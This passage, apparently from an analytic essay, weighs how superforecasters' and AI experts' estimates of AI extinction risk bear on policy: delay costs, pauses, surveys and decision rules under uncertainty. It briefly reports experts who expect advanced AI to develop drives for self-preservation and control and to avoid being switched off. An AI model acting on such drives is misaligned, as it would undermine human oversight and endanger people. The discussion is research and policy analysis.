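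Discounting also means that the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 42 years after the takeover when θ = 1, or at least 196 years after it when θ = 1.5. Most people would presumably refuse, which is a reason to be wary of 3% discounting when the loss includes everyone who would have lived later.

At θ = 2, Jones's limit for 10% growth is more than 4,000 times the 0.001% that Growiec and Prettner get with even faster growth. The main reason seems to be that they assume life is worth far more. In their model, consumption has positive value only above a subsistence minimum, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. They appear to have measured consumption in dollars per year and set the minimum at one dollar. At θ = 2, this ratio makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses six.

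If the subsistence minimum were $2 a day instead, people would consume about 64 times the minimum, and the tolerable risk at θ = 2 would rise from 0.001% to 0.84%. The two forecasts would then lead to different choices. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption, as Jones assumes, the tolerable risk would be 7.8%, and people should accept the AI under both forecasts. The finding that the gap never matters therefore depends on the subsistence minimum as well as on θ.

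Their limits also apply only once AI has taken over, which is a narrower condition than powerful AI existing. With the illustrative values they matched to the superforecasters' 0.38%, 19% of takeovers end in doom. A planner with θ = 1 would still accept that risk at 30% growth and 3% discounting, but one with θ = 1.5 would not. Someone with a low overall estimate of the risk could therefore have good reason to oppose handing control to AI.

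### What a one-year delay costs

People are more likely to face a choice between building powerful AI now or later than between building it now or never. A delay could give researchers time to make it safer, but people the AI would have saved might die in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of everyone alive.

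If we count only people who are alive now, and count their lives equally, a one-year delay is worthwhile when

p × r > 0.75% × d

where p and r have the same meaning as before and d is the share of deaths that safe AI would prevent. If AI would soon end nearly all deaths, the delay costs 0.75% of the people alive. That is more than the superforecasters' entire 0.38%, so on their forecast the delay can't be worthwhile however much safer it makes AI. On the experts' 3%, it is worthwhile if it removes a quarter of the risk.

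Delay also postpones faster economic growth. The last three rows of the next table show the loss from waiting a year for growth to rise from 2% to 10%, calculated with Jones's equations. They exclude deaths and, unlike the first two rows, include people not yet born, at a discount.

| What the delay postpones | Cost of one year, as a chance of extinction | r needed at 0.38% | r needed at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
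| An end to nearly all deaths | 0.75% | 197% (impossible) | 25% |
| A tenth fewer deaths | 0.075% | 20% | 2.5% |
| 10% growth, θ = 1 | 0.72% | 189% (impossible) | 24% |
| 10% growth, θ = 2 | 0.19% | 50% | 6.4% |
| 10% growth, θ = 3 | 0.11% | 29% | 3.6% |

The choice of forecast matters more here than for a cheap reporting rule. Someone could plausibly expect a year of intensive safety work to remove 10% of the risk. For an AI that would cut deaths by a tenth, that reduction would justify the delay at the experts' 3% risk but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%. If the AI also brought 10% growth and θ were 2, the delay would have to remove about 9% of the risk at the experts' forecast and 70% at the superforecasters'.

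Counting every death equally may overstate the harm of delay in the second row. Most people who die in a given year are old, and an AI that only improved medicine might give them fewer extra years than an average person would lose in an extinction. If preventing a death added ten years of life and each extinction death took away 40, the required reductions would fall to about 5% for an extinction risk of 0.38% and 0.6% for a risk of 3%. This adjustment wouldn't apply to an AI that cured ageing, because the old would have as much to gain as the young.

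Giving weight to future generations also makes delay easier to justify. If extinction were ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, the required reductions in the first row would fall to 20% and 2.5%, the same as in the second row.

For people who care mainly about whether humanity survives, delay is bad because it prolongs other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, that a safe AI might end. As Bostrom summarises it, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this background danger against the one-off risk of launching AI. Waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of safety work lowers the AI risk by more than the yearly risk from everything else.

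Subtracting the tournament's AI medians from its medians for all threats leaves a background risk of about 0.008% a year on the superforecasters' figures and 0.04% on the experts'. To offset a year of that risk, a one-year delay has to remove about 2% of the AI risk on the superforecasters' figures and 1.3% on the experts'. These thresholds are close because the experts also think the other dangers are greater. The figures are rough because the experts' median for all threats includes specialists in other fields, but they suggest that people who care only about survival could agree about a delay despite very different estimates of AI risk.

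Longer delays are harder to justify for the sake of people alive now. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and end nearly all deaths, about 7% of people alive at the start would die because of the delay, which is more than the total risk under either forecast. If it would prevent only a tenth of deaths, that figure would be about 0.7%. A delay that removed a quarter of the extinction risk would then be worthwhile under the experts' 3% forecast, but not under the superforecasters' 0.38%.

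Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that proposal with five others. Growiec and Prettner list his estimate of the chance of doom as 70%. At a risk that high, even a delay that lost 7% of lives would be worthwhile if it removed about a tenth of the danger. He and the superforecasters could disagree about the delay even if they agreed on how many lives AI might save.

### How long would be worth waiting?

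Bostrom compares launching superintelligence with risky surgery for a fatal condition. He assumes that people now alive would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, but about 1,400 years if it led to medicine that kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If people must choose between launching immediately and never launching, launching gives them more expected years of life unless its chance of killing everyone is above 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are both far below these limits, so the gap between them doesn't change that choice.

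The gap between superforecasters and experts matters more when people can wait for AI to become safer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes tables for starting risks of 1% and 5%, but not for the two groups' estimates of 0.38% and 3%. At 1%, it is best to launch immediately unless safety work removes 99% of the remaining risk each year, in which case the best delay is 1.7 months. At 5%, it is best to wait about seven months if safety work halves the risk each year, or eight months if it removes 90%, but to launch immediately if it removes only 10%.

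Bostrom's waiting times fit a yearly death rate of 2.5%, which corresponds to a remaining life expectancy of 40 years if the risk of dying is the same every year. Only about 0.75% of people actually die each year, because the world's population is fairly young, and this lower rate is more relevant for short delays. The next table applies his model to the tournament's numbers with both rates.

| Remaining risk removed each year | 0.38%, Bostrom's death rate | 3%, Bostrom's death rate | 0.38%, actual death rate | 3%, actual death rate |
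|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 50% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 20 months |
| 90% | No delay | 5.5 months | 1.3 months | 12 months |
| 99% | No delay | 4.5 months | 2.5 months | 8 months |

At the actual death rate, the two forecasts lead to different choices about whether to wait at all only if safety work removes between about 20% and 83% of the remaining risk each year. If safety work progresses more slowly, waiting isn't worthwhile under either forecast, and if it progresses faster, some delay is worthwhile under both. Very fast progress shortens the best delay under the 3% forecast, because most of the danger is gone within months.

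These results count only expected years of life. Bostrom also tries a 3% discount rate, which makes waiting more attractive because the extra centuries of life count for less. At a starting risk of 5%, with safety work halving the risk each year, this lengthens the best delay only from 6.8 months to 7.5 months. If he also assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good, the best choice at the same starting risk and rate of safety progress is to launch immediately.

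Houlden adds pauses to Jones's model of growth, starting from a yearly risk of 1% while the AI is running and growth of 30%. A six-month pause lowers the yearly risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In his results, the pause improves welfare only if θ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%. At best, it raises the value of the future by 3.27%. In other cases the pause lowers that value, sometimes by about 0.4%, because it delays the benefits of growth.

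Houlden then lets the length of the pause vary, with the yearly risk falling by about 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In some cases the best pause is five years, which lowers the yearly risk to 0.6%, or 13 years, which lowers it to 0.27%. In August 2025, he added a correction because his program had sometimes returned a pause that was better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not the best overall. The corrected version finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed, so the original results made pausing look less attractive than it is in his model.

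Even so, we can learn little from Houlden's pauses about the choice between 0.38% and 3%. His examples involve much more risk than either tournament forecast unless people use the AI only briefly. At 1% a year, the total risk reaches 3% after about three years.

### Would waiting make AI safer?

A delay improves safety only if people use the time well. Houlden himself thinks a pause alone is unlikely to produce safer AI and should come with investment in safety research. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. It might, for example, push development into secret or military projects, where outsiders could no longer check it.

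The timing of a pause also matters, because researchers may learn more from studying a nearly finished system than from preparing for one that doesn't exist yet. In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom favours moving quickly to very capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A year's pause leads to roughly the same number of deaths whenever it happens, so if a late pause removed more of the extinction risk than an early one, it would be worthwhile at a lower level of risk. But developers would have to recognise the right moment to pause and be able to stop the system from causing harm before deployment.

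A rival could cancel the benefit of delay. Suppose a careful developer could halve its system's risk by waiting a year, but a careless rival might meanwhile launch a system twice as dangerous as the developer's present one. Waiting lowers the expected risk only if the rival's chance of launching first is below one in three. That limit is the same whether the developer's present system has a 0.38% or a 3% chance of causing extinction, because the other risks are multiples of that one. People deciding whether to delay would learn more from finding out how far behind the rival is than from settling which forecast is right.

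Agreeing on the size of the risk wouldn't necessarily make rivals stop, either. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he argues that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. He says spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk, presumably because a safer system can tempt such people to launch sooner. In discussing θ, Growiec and Prettner say that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make the decision, and that they may be far more willing to gamble than the people they decide for.

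### Do ordinary preferences apply to extinction?

Economists estimate θ from ordinary choices, such as how much people save. The models assume the same number describes how humanity should weigh extra wealth against extinction. Growiec and Prettner call this "uncharted territory" and ask readers to treat their results with caution. Jones also says his results are neither predictions nor recommendations, according to Stanford GSB Insights' *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise* (2024).

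In Jones's model, a 10% chance of human extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner suggest an evolutionary reason for that view. A species can continue only if some of its members survive to have children, so evolution may have favoured greater caution about dangers that threaten everyone at once.

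Even if θ is the same for everyone, the acceptable risk depends on how rich people are. At θ = 2, with 10% growth and no health benefits, Jones's equations give a limit of 4.9% for someone with average American consumption, about 10% for someone who consumes half as much, and 2.4% for someone who consumes twice as much. The richest person's choice would depend on which forecast is right, while the other two should accept the AI under either forecast. A single limit for the whole world leaves out these differences, and people in poor countries may have the most to gain from growth.

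Critics of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object that he counts the lives of existing people but leaves out much of what those people care about. Commenters on LessWrong argued that ordinary people want their children to be happy and humanity to continue, even if they won't be there to see it. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting longer, but concern for ageing parents favours hurrying. He also said he was working out the consequences of one moral view, which he wouldn't endorse as the whole truth. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper's support for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, so if Bostrom is right about the medical benefits, he would have more to lose from a long delay than most people.

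Another commenter complained that Bostrom gives too little attention to other ways of extending life. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer for superintelligence, but noted that it has been slow so far. If other treatments could prevent half the deaths that a delay in AI would otherwise cause, the share of people who would die because of a one-year delay would fall from 0.75% to about 0.38% in the most optimistic case. To be worthwhile, the delay would then have to remove about an eighth of the extinction risk if the experts are right, but nearly all of it if the superforecasters are.

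## Do people with lower estimates want different policies?

If people chose policies by break-even reasoning, those with low and high estimates of the risk would mostly agree about precautions with small downsides, such as safety research and incident reports, and disagree more often about those with large downsides, such as delaying far more capable AI. Surveys give only a rough idea of whether this happens, because they tend to measure how worried people are about AI rather than what probability they give to extinction.

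### What AI experts want

Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 people who had worked or published in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or on AI safety. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for three of these statements.

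| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Field found that one camp saw future AI as a tool that had no goals of its own and that people could always switch off, and thought the risks were overstated. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

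The camps differed a lot over how soon to build AGI. Field asked when people should build it, defining it as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Those who wanted it sooner tended to take the risk less seriously. People who answered "soon" leaned towards agreeing that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (an average of 3.4), while people who answered "never" mostly disagreed (1.8).

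The respondents differed much less over safety research. Although 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, only 17% agreed that safety work often wastes time, so at least 26% agreed with the first statement but not the second. And 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 20% thought this while also thinking the risks are overstated. Industry respondents were the most likely to call the risks overstated but the least likely, even compared with safety researchers, to call safety work a waste of time.

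The break-even calculations predict roughly this pattern, but the evidence for it is limited. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and the industry and safety groups probably had fewer than 20 members each. Someone could also agree that researchers should be concerned and still oppose spending $5 billion a year on the problem.

Field suspects that some of the sceptics don't know the arguments. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would share some intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, accounting for about 5% of the variation). The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Unfamiliarity also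 can't explain the scepticism of those in the institute's 2023 collaboration, who knew the arguments well.

### The public and national security specialists

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to say it requires regulation. Political ideology, trust in government and trust in technology companies were not significantly related to that view.

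Lundgren and Tallberg also showed respondents pairs of hypothetical regulations and asked which they preferred. Respondents chose rules aimed at safety over rules aimed at innovation by 12 percentage points, and the preference was stronger among those who thought AI risky. But respondents on average rated even the less popular kinds of regulation above the midpoint of the scale, so some regulation probably has support beyond the most worried people.

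Other considerations seem to affect what kind of regulation people want. Respondents in five of the countries preferred international rules to national ones, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg link this to the two countries' position as the leading AI powers. They also suggest that hopes of economic growth explain why the preference for safety over innovation was weakest in China and India. Both explanations are plausible, but seven countries are too few to test them, and no respondent gave a probability of extinction.

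The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, came close to asking people for their break-even probability in a survey described in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). It asked current and former national security officials and other specialists about a catastrophe in which AI kills at least 10 million people. Of the respondents, 40% put the chance of this by 2050 at 5% or more, and 61% said the probability of an AI catastrophe was at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI.

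If both answers refer to the same catastrophe, at least 21% of respondents gave a probability below 5% and still considered it too high or just at the limit of what is acceptable. People with fairly low estimates can therefore have even lower thresholds for acceptable risk. Those thresholds shouldn't be applied directly to the tournament's numbers, because 10 million deaths is only about 0.1% of humanity. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, funded the survey.

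Of the 42 respondents who answered separate questions on cybersecurity, 93% favoured mandatory rules to reduce cyber risks from AI, and 88% expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains for cyber defence. At least 81% must have held both views, so expecting large benefits hardly reduced support for regulation in this group. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that not many of these people have called for regulation in public, despite their strong private agreement.

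### What the forecasters might support

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. These are predictions of what governments will do. Someone can expect a restriction and oppose it, so the forecasts don't measure which policies either group wants.

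In the same survey, the experts' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about twice the superforecasters'. The superforecasters did not think restrictions were more likely than the experts did, at least for this kind of restriction and this decade. One might expect them to have thought so if their lower figure depended mainly on governments stepping in to regulate AI.

Groups with similar forecasts can also want different policies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, and the public gave 59%. Yet 57.1% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of the economists. The two groups may have expected different effects from the guarantee, or cared about different things. None of the six policies in the study was meant to prevent extinction,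 but there is no obvious reason forecasts would determine policy preferences more closely for extinction.

Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, wondered in an interview whether the organisers had focused on the wrong thing (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). He thought that if superforecasters and experts were asked whether AI developers should face a liability regime, which would make them pay for harm their systems cause, they might all reply "Yeah, of course". He had no data on this, but the guess is reasonable because liability costs a developer relatively little if its systems turn out to be safe.

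Karger called the superforecasters' 1% estimate for extinction from all causes by 2100 a large probability for such an event, and said the same of the experts' 6%. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, was struck that the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration gave a 30% chance of very bad outcomes from AI within a thousand years. She thought this supported many of the precautions that worried people want, though perhaps with less urgency. But urgency is a large part of the policy dispute. Someone who expects the danger in 200 years can support safety research today and still see no reason to delay AI or limit computing power.

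A low estimate did affect a decision for a few people. Karger recalls that three superforecasters declined to join the tournament because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and didn't expect to enjoy the forecasting. They presumably wouldn't want governments to spend much on the problem either. Without them, the superforecasters who took part may be more worried than superforecasters in general, so 0.38% could be higher than what the whole group believes.

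### Leaders who fear AI and build it

The heads of some AI companies give much higher estimates than either tournament median. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Elon Musk of xAI at 10–30%. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said superintelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. All three companies continue to build more powerful systems.

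These estimates cover more than extinction, and they are interview remarks rather than considered forecasts. Even so, if probability alone determined which policies people want, these men should be more eager to stop AI development than almost any superforecaster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites Amodei's estimate in support of a worldwide halt.

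Company leaders' views of their rivals could explain the difference. The head of a company might put the risk at 20% but expect it to rise to 21% if the company closed and less careful competitors took its place. The same leader could, without contradiction, support a halt that applied to every company.

Large expected benefits could also explain why Amodei continues to build AI. In Jones's growth model, with a risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable extinction risk is 29% for an AI that brings 10% growth and halves the death rate. Amodei's whole range is below that limit. So he may believe his own estimate and still build AI because he expects a lot from it or is unusually willing to gamble.

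A less flattering explanation is that these leaders gain money and influence from building AI, while everyone would share the harm. Also, people who fear AI and think that building it would only make matters worse rarely end up running AI companies. Public statements aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but they do show that someone's estimate of the risk is a poor guide to what they will do about it, at least when they have this much at stake.

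### Would a different estimate change anyone's mind?

In the surveys, people who worry more about AI tend to be more supportive of regulation, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. A person who dislikes technology companies might both exaggerate the danger and want strict rules, and would still want the rules after accepting a lower estimate. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment can't settle this because they randomly varied the features of the regulations they described, but not how risky their respondents thought AI was. To settle it, researchers have to change people's estimates and see whether their policy preferences change too.

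*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that comes close to testing whether people with lower estimates want different policies. Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that considers superhuman AI extremely dangerous, gave a talk at Harvard and then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a physicist there. Before and after the event, 89 audience members estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Because of that condition, the question is closer than the tournament's to what a regulator needs to know.

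The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. However, there was no control group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him. Kestin and Soares report that people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident, but not whether the same people became more likely to call AI risk a priority.

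It is also much easier to call something a priority than to give something up for it. In a 2023 poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of US voters agreed with the same statement. Yet members of the public surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median estimate of only 2% for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The samples were different, but it seems many people don't need a high estimate to endorse the general aim. By comparison, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median estimate of 5% from AI researchers, who were asked nearly the same question about extinction or disempowerment as in the Harvard survey.

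Field did randomly assign his respondents to read one of four texts, such as a warning about advanced AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell or an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. Agreement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks rose slightly afterwards, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large effect. The texts also hardly changed how serious people thought the risk was, so the experiment can't show how such a change would affect their policy views.

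In a better experiment, researchers would tell some people that the risk is 0.38% and others that it is 3%, then ask both groups about a cheap measure and an expensive one. If people reason according to the break-even formula, the number they hear should affect their answers about the expensive measure more than about the cheap one.

People's estimates might not affect which policies they want, because many people don't seem to attach much meaning to small probabilities. Karger paraphrases an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about extinction from AI and then put the chance at about 15%. The public's estimate fell from 2% to one in 30 million after his team showed people the probabilities of some rare events, although they had learned nothing new about AI. Karger said that people's views about what to do might vary a lot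 with how researchers ask for the probability, or not at all. If they don't vary, the eightfold gap between the superforecasters' and experts' medians is unlikely to explain much of what people want governments to do.

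## What should be done where the two numbers disagree?

The $3 trillion measure from the earlier examples is worth its cost under one forecast but not the other. It would cost about 1% of US output a year for ten years and remove 10% of the extinction risk. With American lives valued as before, it loses about $1.7 trillion if the superforecasters' 0.38% is right and gains about $7.2 trillion if the AI experts' 3% is right. A government that can't tell which group to believe still has to adopt the measure, reject it, put off the decision or find something better.

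### Averaging the forecasts

The measure breaks even at a risk of 0.88%. If a government gives the experts' forecast a weight of w and the superforecasters' forecast the rest, its overall estimate is

0.38% + w × 2.62%

This exceeds 0.88% when w is above about 19%. A government that thinks the superforecasters are four times as likely to be right as the experts should still adopt the measure, because the possible gain is more than four times the possible loss.

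The evidence on accuracy gives little reason to go below 19%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who distrust both numbers, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that anyone who uses them should prefer the superforecasters' number, because past research found that specialists forecast worse than trained generalists. But the two groups were about equally accurate on the tournament's short-range questions, and the experts did better on the ones about AI.

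With equal weights, the ordinary (arithmetic) mean of the two forecasts is 1.69%, and the measure is worth $2.7 trillion more than it costs. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together. That gives 1.07%, and the measure is worth only $0.6 trillion more than it costs. The measure is worth adopting on either mean, but the choice of mean can change the decision on other measures. A measure with the same effect that cost $5 trillion would have a break-even probability of 1.47%, so it would pass on the arithmetic mean and fail on the geometric mean. The choice can also matter for the $3 trillion measure if the weights are unequal. For that measure to pass, the experts' forecast needs a weight of about 41% with geometric averaging, compared with 19% with arithmetic averaging.

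When it is unclear which group to believe, a choice based on expected value should use the arithmetic mean of their estimates. Suppose each group has an even chance of being right about the $5 trillion measure. The government gains $5.2 trillion in one case and loses $3.7 trillion in the other, so on average it gains about $0.75 trillion. If it used the geometric mean, it would turn the measure down.

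The geometric mean makes more sense if both forecasts are rough estimates from the same evidence and the aim is to combine them into one good forecast. *Dissolving AI Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a version of it by default. After a reader objected that the post was too confident about this, its author agreed that there was also a reasonable case for the arithmetic mean. One drawback of the geometric mean is that very low forecasts pull it down sharply. If the superforecasters' number were 10,000 times lower, the geometric mean would fall by a factor of 100, while the arithmetic mean would fall only from 1.69% to 1.5%. A single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and several superforecasters answered zero.

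Both calculations start from medians, which barely reflect the extreme answers within each group. If we crudely put a quarter of the AI experts at their lower quartile of 0.25%, a quarter at their upper quartile of 12% and the rest at 3%, their mean is about 4.6%. The same method gives the superforecasters, whose quartiles are about zero and 1%, a mean of 0.44%. A government that averages the forecasts should therefore probably use a somewhat higher number than 1.69%, although using means gives a few people with extreme views a lot of influence over the result.

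### Choosing the smallest regret

A government that does not want to assign weights to the two numbers can use minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. If it adopts the $3 trillion measure and 0.38% is right, it is $1.7 trillion worse off than if it had done nothing. If it rejects the measure and 3% is right, it misses out on $7.2 trillion, so under this rule it should adopt the measure.

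With two candidate probabilities, the rule comes down to using their midpoint. Adopting has the smaller worst regret when

C < r × S × (p_low + p_high) / 2

This is the same test as the arithmetic mean with equal weights, so the rule leads to the same choice as trusting both groups equally, even though it seems to avoid judging which is more credible. Someone with good evidence that one group is more credible has no reason to ignore it.

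Averaging and minimax regret give different answers if the government can adopt part of the measure. If costs and benefits both grow in proportion to its size, averaging still favours adopting all of it, but minimax regret favours adopting about 81%. At that level, the government would spend $2.4 trillion, and its regret would be $1.4 trillion whichever group was right. This is a sensible hedge for someone who wants to limit the worst mistake, but if both groups get equal weight, it gives up about half a trillion dollars on average compared with full adoption.

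### Preparing for the worst

A more cautious government might act on the highest credible probability. At 3%, it should adopt the measure and be willing to pay up to $10.2 trillion for the same reduction in risk. It can't plan for the worst outcome instead, because the worst outcome is to pay for the measure and go extinct anyway, which would be a reason to reject any precaution that might fail.

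The usual objection to this approach is that the highest estimate determines the decision, whatever the superforecasters think. If the government also listens to the quarter of AI experts who gave 12% or more, it should pay at least $41 trillion to remove a tenth of the risk. If it listens to Daniel Kokotajlo, whose estimate is 70%, it should pay $238 trillion, which is nearly eight years of US output. Minimax regret has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because the midpoint between 0.38% and 70% would still justify spending about $120 trillion.

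Karger and colleagues describe a similar problem in debates about research that could help terrorists. Under a broad version of the precautionary principle, any credible authority can veto a study by thinking of a plausible way to misuse it. They worry that this would stop useful research as well as dangerous research, but they are equally wary of allowing everything.

Worst-case reasoning also doesn't reliably favour precaution, because the answer depends on which worst case people consider. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Suppose a $3 trillion restriction might raise the risk by 1% of its present level. If it did, and the 3% estimate is right, the country would pay for the restriction and suffer another $1 trillion of expected loss. Someone who feared that outcome most would reject the restriction.

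A weaker form of the argument is more convincing. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that if there is even a 1% chance that we will develop a technology within a decade that we can't be confident of surviving, we should urgently investigate and take precautions. Someone could accept this and still put the probability of extinction at 0.38%, because developing such a technology is much more likely than dying from it. But the argument doesn't specify which precautions to take, and it supports funding research much more strongly than spending $3 trillion.

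### Waiting to learn more

Finding out for certain which group is right before deciding would be worth about $0.85 trillion to a government that gives the two groups equal weight. It would be worth the most, about $1.4 trillion, to a government that gives the experts a 19% weight, because that government would be almost indifferent between its options.

In the institute's 2023 collaboration, even the answer to one of the best near-term questions was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that for at least half the participants in each group, some question was at least 5–10% as informative as knowing for certain whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. But in many cases, resolving one side's doubts would not persuade the other.

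There are reasons to be a little more hopeful. The participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study disagreed much more than the tournament's groups did. The researchers also don't know how the questions are correlated, and several answers together might shift people more than any single answer would.

Even so, weak evidence can be worthless, because information helps only if it could change the decision. Suppose some warning event has a 60% chance of happening by 2030 if the experts are right and a 40% chance if the superforecasters are. If it doesn't happen, a government that began with even weights should lower the experts' weight to 40%, which puts its estimate of the risk at 1.4%, still well above the 0.88% threshold. It would adopt the measure whether or not the event happened, so it gains nothing by waiting.

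Stronger evidence could be useful. If the event had a 90% chance on the experts' view and a 50% chance on the superforecasters', its absence would lower the experts' weight to about 17%, and the government should reject the measure. Having that option is worth about $67 billion on average. But the measure wouldn't reduce any risk during the wait, which would cost about $31 billion using the tournament's medians for 2030. The measure might also work less well if it started late. If r fell only slightly, from 10% to 9.9%, the government would lose about another $49 billion, and waiting would no longer be worthwhile.

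It may be better to start now and review the decision later. Karger and colleagues cite simulations in which policymakers could rely on short-range forecasts instead of long-range ones with acceptable losses, provided they could still adjust their decisions as new data came in. A government could spend $1.2 trillion on the measure over the first four years and cancel the rest if the warning event hadn't happened by then. If each year's spending brings a proportionate share of the benefit, this approach keeps about $40 billion of the $67 billion without delaying the measure. It wouldn't work for a measure that has no effect until it is complete.

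### Finding a measure that passes under both

The government could also look for a different measure. One that removes 10% of the risk passes at both 0.38% and 3% if it costs less than $1.3 trillion. Keeping only the best parts of the original measure might also produce one that passes at both. Suppose those parts cost $500 billion and remove 5% of the risk, and the other $2.5 trillion removes another 5%.

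| Option | Net benefit if 0.38% is right | Net benefit if 3% is right | Average at even weights | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | $7.2 trillion |
| Best parts only | $0.1 trillion | $4.6 trillion | $2.4 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| Whole measure | −$1.7 trillion | $7.2 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $1.9 trillion |

People who trust different forecasts could agree on the best parts of the measure, which are better than doing nothing under either forecast. But averaging and minimax regret still favour the whole measure. Stopping at the best parts gives up almost $0.4 trillion on average, and $2.6 trillion if the experts are right. That loss may be worth accepting for a policy that lasts, since a programme that half the country considers wasteful could easily lose its funding after an election.

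The smaller measure also limits the disagreement to the $2.5 trillion beyond the first $500 billion. That spending has a break-even probability of 1.47%. If it cost $3 trillion instead, its break-even probability would be about 1.76%, and a government that gives the two groups' forecasts equal weight should fund only the best parts.

The government could also choose a measure that costs money only if the danger comes closer. In the survey after the tournament, the median risk, assuming AGI exists by 2070, was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. Suppose the government pays the $3 trillion only if AGI arrives, and the measure then removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The break-even probability is still 0.88%, so the measure is now worth its cost on both groups' figures. The superforecasters' median is only just above break-even, and the survey had flaws, so this result is fragile.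 The government would also have to recognise AGI in time and be ready to act quickly, which means paying for some preparation in advance.

Some measures have no version that suits both sides. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that compromise is often unlikely to work because the same policy can reduce one danger and increase another. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate the market and leave society more exposed to ordinary misuse and accidents. Releasing models openly could have the opposite effects. In the break-even formula, the two sides disagree about whether r is positive or negative, and halving the policy's size doesn't change the sign of r.

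### The objection to using either number

All of these methods, except perhaps the last, make sense only if 0.38% and 3% are worth using. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use them at all. They accept that forecasts of extinction may be useful in academic research or to companies, so their objection applies to a state that restricts what people may do but not to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

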